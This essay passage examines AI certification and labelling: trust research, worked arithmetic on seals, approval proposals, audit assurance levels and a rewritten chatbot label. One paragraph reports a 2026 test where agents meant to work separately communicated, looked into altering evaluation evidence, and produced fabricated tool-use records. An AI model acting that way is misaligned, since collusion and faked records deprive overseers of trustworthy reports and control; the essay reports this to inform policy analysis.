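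People can also give too much weight to a single result. Tausch and colleagues told half of their participants that the adviser had earned 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. These reported returns changed ratings of trust and dependability far more than certification or verification had, even though participants had also read that the market was partly responsible. A sound adviser can lose money in a bad market.

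### Reading too much into a seal, a score or a name

People often assume a label covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but shoppers who saw it also expected better products. Houston and Taylor called this the expectation gap. A buyer would be making the same mistake if they took an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a chatbot gives good answers.

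Some AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which works like a small label. The scores are accurate if, for example, answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, tested how people respond to inaccurate scores. People found it hard to notice that the scores were too high or too low, relied on the system less appropriately and made worse decisions.

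In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people how accurate the scores were. This helped them recognise the inaccurate ones, but they then trusted the system too little and rejected too much good advice, so their decisions did not improve. Even an accurate warning may not help people if they don't know how much to adjust for it.

A product's name can also influence people. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 US drivers on five driver-assistance systems for a 2020 paper. He told them the systems' names but not the carmakers'. Of the drivers asked about Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the other four systems, the figure was 33 per cent or lower. These included Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving.

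Some drivers surely knew Autopilot was Tesla's and had heard other things about it, so the name may not explain the whole difference. But the ranking was wrong, and that mistake could get someone killed. Even a certifier that carefully limits its claims in a report can lose control of how people interpret them if the vendor gives the product a name like "SafeChat" and prints the seal beside it.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

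In most of these experiments, researchers asked people about one system at a time, but Erlei and colleagues built a small market of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. In each round, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or hand it to one of the systems. There were three kinds of task, with ten rounds of each.

Each system had one score for accuracy and another for data quality, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score and others saw only the accuracy score. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were poor. A further group saw both scores in a market where poor systems were common.

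Without scores, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were poor. They learned only a little from round to round.

Showing the accuracy score did not make people use AI more often, but it helped them choose better systems. This benefit was large enough to make up for a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

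Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. In this experiment, a good system never looked bad, but a poor one could have a high accuracy score and a hidden weakness in its data. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the poor systems have a high accuracy score:

| Poor systems, out of ten | Good systems with a high score | Poor systems with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system is poor |
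|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 67% |

The same score deserves much less trust in the second market. Erlei and colleagues also found that people became worse at interpreting and using the scores as poor systems became more common, so the arithmetic is only part of the explanation.

The group that saw both scores could identify the good systems, which were right 90 per cent of the time, and avoided the poor ones. Even with this better information, they trusted the good systems too little. They delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions and gained around 20 per cent less than they would have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may dislike the risk of relying on a machine.

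Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure may do more good than complete disclosure. Their results show more clearly that simple disclosure helps than that it beats complete disclosure, which they tested only where poor systems were common. The scores in the experiment were genuine, and each described performance on a narrow task with a right answer. A real-world label for a general-purpose assistant has neither advantage, so the experiment probably shows close to the best that a label of this kind can do.

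### Which certifiers people prefer

People care who issues a label. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) suggests that consumers approve of non-profit certifiers more than for-profit ones. In a 2026 interview study with 15 experts and 15 lay users, summarised by OwnYourAI, both groups preferred independent certifiers and wanted mandatory certification, real-world testing and frequent checks for high-risk AI. The lay users viewed certification more positively than the experts did, which is a reason for caution because the experts presumably know more about its limits.

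The experts also wanted medical certification to assess doctors and AI systems working together. This fits the earlier finding that people did far worse with a language model's help than the model did alone.

Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, examined which features of a certificate make a system seem trustworthy. The frequency of the certifier's checks and the criteria it used had a moderate effect, while self-certification had hardly any. For high-risk uses, people gave more weight to a certificate for the AI application itself than to one for the development process or the company's management. For low-risk uses, certificates for management worked best.

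Preferences are a less reliable guide when people don't understand the options. In the 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants understood seals for mathematical verification the least but wanted verification the most. Similarly, people in the FinBot experiment who heard about the proof felt they understood the adviser better. A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and few customers could say what that property was.

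People can act on these preferences only if they can tell how a product got its label. For example, someone who gives little weight to self-certification should discount a CE marking without a notified body's number after it, but can do so only if they know what the missing number means.

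## Whether an imperfect label is better than none

A labelling scheme that lets many bad products through may still leave people better off, because they would have even less information without it. But if people stop checking what a product does because it has a label, the scheme may leave them worse off. The following calculation compares the two effects using invented numbers.

### Better choices and fewer checks

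In a hypothetical market of 1,000 AI systems, 300 are unsafe. Every vendor applies for a seal, and the certifier passes 95 per cent of the safe systems and 40 per cent of the unsafe ones.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Share that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Systems with the seal | 665 | 120 | 15.3% |
| Systems that failed | 35 | 180 | 83.7% |

A buyer who picks a system with the seal is about half as likely to get an unsafe one as a buyer who picks at random.

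Now suppose that people check 60 per cent of a system's outputs when there is no seal, but only 10 per cent when the system has one, and that a check always catches a problem. Their exposure is the share of outputs that come from an unsafe system and that nobody checks:

Without a seal: 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 per cent

With a seal: 0.153 × 0.90 = 13.8 per cent

So the seal leaves people slightly more exposed, even though it leads them to better products. It helps only if they keep checking more than about 22 per cent of outputs. With a stricter certifier that passes no more than 34 per cent of unsafe systems, the seal would reduce exposure even if people checked only 10 per cent of outputs.

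A fall from 60 to 10 per cent would be drastic. In the experiment on bacterial infestations, people with a certified system reported only slightly less vigilance than the others. If the seal reduced checking only to 50 per cent, exposure would drop to 7.6 per cent, and the seal would be well worth having. But those people rated their vigilance before using the system, and someone who has relied on a certified product for a year may check much less.

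The calculation also assumes that everyone switches to products with the seal. If people keep using the same mix of systems and check the sealed ones less, exposure rises to 18 per cent. All of the benefit comes from choosing better systems, so a company gets none of it when a system it already uses earns the seal, but its staff may still check less.

Saving work can justify some extra exposure. In the original example, the seal saves 500 checks per 1,000 outputs and lets through about 18 more unchecked outputs from unsafe systems. If each check takes two minutes and one in 50 outputs from an unsafe system is harmful, people save about 47 hours for every extra harmful output. That trade-off is good for advertising copy but terrible for insulin doses.

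The result gets much worse if unsafe vendors are more likely to apply than safe ones. If all the unsafe vendors apply but only half of the safe ones do, 26.5 per cent of the systems with the seal are unsafe, and people have to check about 55 per cent of outputs to be no worse off than before. If slightly more than half of the applicants are unsafe, systems with the seal are worse than the market average, as happened with TRUSTe's privacy seals.

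### The case for labelling now

Buyers are already choosing AI systems, often with little information beyond the vendor's own claims. Peter Cihon and colleagues argued in *AI Certification* (2021) that certificates can narrow the knowledge gap between developers and everyone else, and give companies a reason to act on the ethical principles they publish.

A second argument, made by an international group of experts in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), is that good tests won't appear until there is demand for them. Certifiers have to pay for tools and training, and developers have to organise their records for auditors. Neither will do so unless they expect customers to ask for certificates. Governments could start to create that demand by favouring certified systems in their own purchasing, and the group thought that even informal notice of a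 requirement a year or two away would help.

The group admitted that the first certificates would be incomplete. It listed nine features of AI that ordinary certification cannot handle, including outputs that vary by chance, data that change over time, and products assembled from parts that nobody can inspect. It proposed to work around these problems by examining companies' processes, assessing likely impacts and monitoring systems in use, while researchers looked for better methods.

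Its contributors included people from Ernst & Young and from Armilla, which sells warranties for AI systems, so some of them stood to gain from a market for certificates. Demand for certificates also doesn't guarantee demand for strict tests, since a vendor will usually prefer the easiest test that its customers accept. The group's response was that governments have to set the objectives and oversee the certifiers. Otherwise, it warned, buyers won't be able to compare certificates. It cited a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI, from which a developer can pick whichever suits it.

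A certificate also does not necessarily restrain advertising. UiPath promised its customers "complete confidence" based on two certificates. A scheme can challenge a marketing claim only if it controls what vendors say about the result.

Still, people who want to wait before labelling AI systems rarely say what they are waiting for. Crash tests were incomplete for decades too, and regulators and insurers improved them while people were using the results.

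### Calls for approval before release

Some prominent people in AI now want something stronger than a label. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that polices US stockbrokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), leading companies would at first share new models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. SiliconANGLE reported that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the US.

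In an October interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, Hassabis warned that legislators who rush to regulate a technology before they understand it will almost certainly get the rules wrong, and that wrong rules are worse than none (summarised in 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). He therefore wants to start testing now and attach legal consequences later.

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported on 8 October that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, wants an approval system like the FDA's for new drugs. Companies would have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. A Chinese report on the same interview, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026), adds that Hinton guessed there might be only a year or two before the situation gets much worse.

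Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants to move quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his proposed federal agency could block model releases from its first day.

Hassabis's condition is the most useful of these ideas for labels, because somebody could check whether the tests meet it. Canal, a commentator quoted in The Deep View, suggests that the standards body should publish predictions of how the next models will score and let the public grade its accuracy. This would be a good start, but the body could predict test scores perfectly and still learn nothing about real use. It would be better to predict how often a model will cause a given kind of incident in its first six months on sale, then compare that prediction with the actual number.

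Hinton's comparison with drug approval is weaker than it looks. A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease in particular patients, and trials can measure the drug's effect on people like them. An FDA for AI would have to decide how much evidence is enough for an assistant whose uses nobody can list. Many buyers would also take its approval to mean that the assistant is safe in general.

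### The case for waiting

In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue that there is no established science or rigorous set of measures for judging whether a general-purpose model is safe. Most industries base safety requirements on how people use a product. Janků and colleagues think this fails for AI because one model can do many jobs, and they compare such a model to a pencil that could turn into a gun. They would base the requirements on what a model can do, even if its owner uses it only for trivial tasks.

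Depp opposes official certificates for other reasons in *Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay for the Committee for Justice, a US advocacy group. His main example is an OpenAI test from July 2026, in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity problems. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some looked into altering the evidence that evaluators would inspect. Outside investigators later found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed contained fabricated records of tool use. A certifier therefore can't safely assume that even its own test records are genuine.

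Depp concludes that no finite test can certify a changing system as safe. He is right, but this argument doesn't apply to narrower labels, such as one that reports a failure rate on a stated set of requests. His other objections apply to narrow labels too.

**Weak tests may become permanent.** Once a benchmark is part of an official scheme, companies build their products and paperwork around it, and Depp fears that a flawed one will become fixed in law. British officials had a similar worry when they declined to certify assurance processes. As a partial remedy, Cihon and colleagues suggested building certificates around durable governance requirements and updating the technical requirements as the technology changes. But the durable part of the certificate would then describe the company rather than the product.

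**Responsibility may shift from the developer to the certifier.** Depp gives examples from US medical law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device barred patients from suing under state law over its approved design and labelling. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue the maker of a brand-name drug, because the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. But in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, it blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label. A patient's right to sue could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

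This is a serious objection to a carelessly written law, but legislators can avoid the problem by stating that a certificate is no defence in court. Depp himself recommends that Congress not make passing a federal evaluation an automatic defence. A private seal has no such legal force, although it might still impress a jury.

**Large companies may benefit most.** An audit that costs $200,000 (an invented figure) would take a fifth of a company's annual revenue if it earns $1 million, but only 0.02 per cent if it earns $1 billion. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. According to IT之家, Hinton put the cost of getting a drug past the FDA at around a billion dollars and thought AI should face at least a comparable requirement. Very few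 AI developers could pay that much for approval.

Hassabis proposes exempting startup and university models that are not among the most advanced, according to The Decoder. An exemption works for a compulsory test, but it doesn't help a startup whose customers have begun to insist on a voluntary seal, because its product would still lack one. Public money for small companies' audits would help more.

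The market for certifiers can fail in the same two ways. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a UK government blog post, warned of a race to the bottom in which certifiers grant certificates to products that don't meet the requirements. Honest certifiers also lose out, because buyers stop trusting their certificates. But if the standards for becoming a certifier are too high, they keep out new firms with better methods.

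Depp would replace the certificate with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use under specified conditions. Customers, auditors and insurers could challenge that argument. Janků and colleagues also favour structured arguments, but they would base them on a model's capabilities, whereas Depp would base them on its use. An assurance case suits a bank with its own security team, but a parent choosing a homework app will not read one, so somebody still has to condense it into a label.

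### What each kind of label has to prove

Much of this dispute is about one design, the general safety seal. Other designs need much less from the science.

| Label | What the certifier has to show | Whether current evidence can support it |
|---|---|---|
| General safety seal | The system will behave acceptably in all its real uses | Not for general-purpose models or agents |
| Graded score with a range | How often the system fails on a defined kind of request | Yes, for narrow properties with a well-checked judge |
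| Dated fact sheet on a named configuration | These results came from this system on this date | Yes |
| Warning about a demonstrated fault | The fault is real and other testers can reproduce it | Yes |
| Level of evidence | How much the auditors saw, and how far they relied on the company's word | Yes, at the lower levels |

A seal is defensible for a system with one fixed task, provided the seal names that task. For example, a trial can support the claim "Detects diabetic eye disease in adults, with this camera".

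The range printed beside a graded score would not show whether the test measured the wrong thing or whether the model recognised the test. The certifier can at least base the grade on the worse end of the range. A company that wants a better grade then has a reason to pay for a longer test, which would narrow the range.

A fact sheet is the hardest label to get wrong because its claims are the most modest. But hospitals had accuracy figures for Epic's sepsis model and still could not tell how it would perform on their wards.

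Warnings deserve more attention than they get. Testers can prove that a chatbot can leak private data by recording a few leaks, but they can never prove that it will not. Suppose that testers demonstrate a fault in each of the 180 unsafe systems that failed in the earlier example, and publish a warning about every one. The 35 safe systems that the certifier wrongly rejected get no warning, because they have no fault to demonstrate. Of the 820 systems without a warning, 120 are unsafe, or 14.6 per cent. That is about the same share as among systems with the seal, but the systems without a warning have no seal to encourage people to check less. If people go on checking 60 per cent of outputs, their exposure falls from 12 per cent to 5.9 per cent.

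To justify a warning, a tester needs a lower limit on the failure rate, rather than the upper limit needed for a pass mark. If an agent leaks data in 12 of 200 attempts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least about 3.5 per cent. With one leak in 200 attempts, the lower limit at the same confidence is only about 1 in 3,900, so a warning based on a single failure should not suggest that the fault is common.

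Warnings have drawbacks. Vendors won't print them voluntarily, so a regulator or an independent publisher has to. An untested product also looks the same as one that testers examined and found nothing wrong with. And if warnings became familiar, people might treat a missing warning as a seal of approval.

### Rating the evidence instead of the system

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the most advanced AI developers. A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company or its models are. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

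| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended starting point for advanced AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company's risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
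| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

The paper also proposes that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when one of them fails.

The calculation at the start of this section shows why a buyer should care about the level of an audit. Suppose a light audit passes 40 per cent of unsafe systems, a thorough one passes 10 per cent, and both pass 95 per cent of safe ones. Both auditors report "no serious problem found", but the chance that the system is unsafe is about 15 per cent after the light audit and about 4 per cent after the thorough one. A buyer can't see this difference if the seal leaves out the level. Nobody knows what share of unsafe systems a real AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit would pass, so the levels can be used to rank audits but not yet to calculate these percentages.

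An assurance level is of little use without the audit's findings. Auditors who see more will usually find more faults, so a company that accepts an AAL-2 audit may get a worse report than a rival that stopped at AAL-1. Buyers may also mistake the level for a safety grade. Common Criteria, the computer-security scheme, has long used numbered levels to show how thorough an evaluation was. Windows 2000 earned a fairly high level in 2002, but Microsoft continued to fix security holes in it for years. Words might be wiser than numbers, for example "the auditors relied mainly on documents that the company chose".

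Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that audit, evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would probably gain work if the idea were widely adopted. But the scheme is also unusually modest, since buyers are told that its two highest levels are not available.

### Rewriting a "certified safe" label

A hypothetical homework chatbot called Maple has a "Certified Safe AI for Kids" seal on its website. An independent tester sent it 5,000 different requests that no child should get help with, 500 in each of ten categories. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and people reviewed every flagged answer and found 21 that were harmful, 11 of them about extreme dieting.

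The overall rate is 0.42 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.6 per cent, or 0.8 per cent if the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers. Even if it misses a third, the limit stays below 1 per cent. For dieting, the measured rate is 2.2 per cent, and the lower limit is about 1.2 per cent, so the tester can be confident that Maple does worse than 1 in 100 there. These results could support the following label:

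> In a November 2026 test, Maple gave harmful help on fewer than 1 in 100 typed requests unsuitable for children aged 7 to 12. The rate was higher for requests about extreme dieting, at about 1 in 50. The test did not cover long conversations, pictures or children who try to trick Maple.

A page behind the label would give the details:

- **Product:** Maple 4.2 on the web, with the age setting at 7 to 12. A hash identifies the model, instructions and filters.
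- **Requests:** written by the tester and never shown to Maple's maker. The full list of categories is public, with the result for each.
- **Usefulness:** Maple refused 6 per cent of 1,000 ordinary homework and health questions.
- **Evidence:** the tester used normal customer accounts and saw nothing of the company's internal records.
- **Money:** Maple's maker paid a fixed fee and did not choose the tester.
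- **Expiry:** the result lapses after three months, or as soon as the company changes anything that the hash covers.

Parents can't use the new label to predict how a particular child will fare, because nobody knows how often children send Maple such requests. But the label shows a fault that the old seal would have hidden, and parents can act on that, for instance by choosing another app for a daughter who worries about her weight.

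The new wording is also longer and less flattering, so Maple's maker would surely rather print "Certified Safe". The certifier would therefore have to require the maker to print the full text whenever it uses the certifier's name, and check the website as well as the chatbot.
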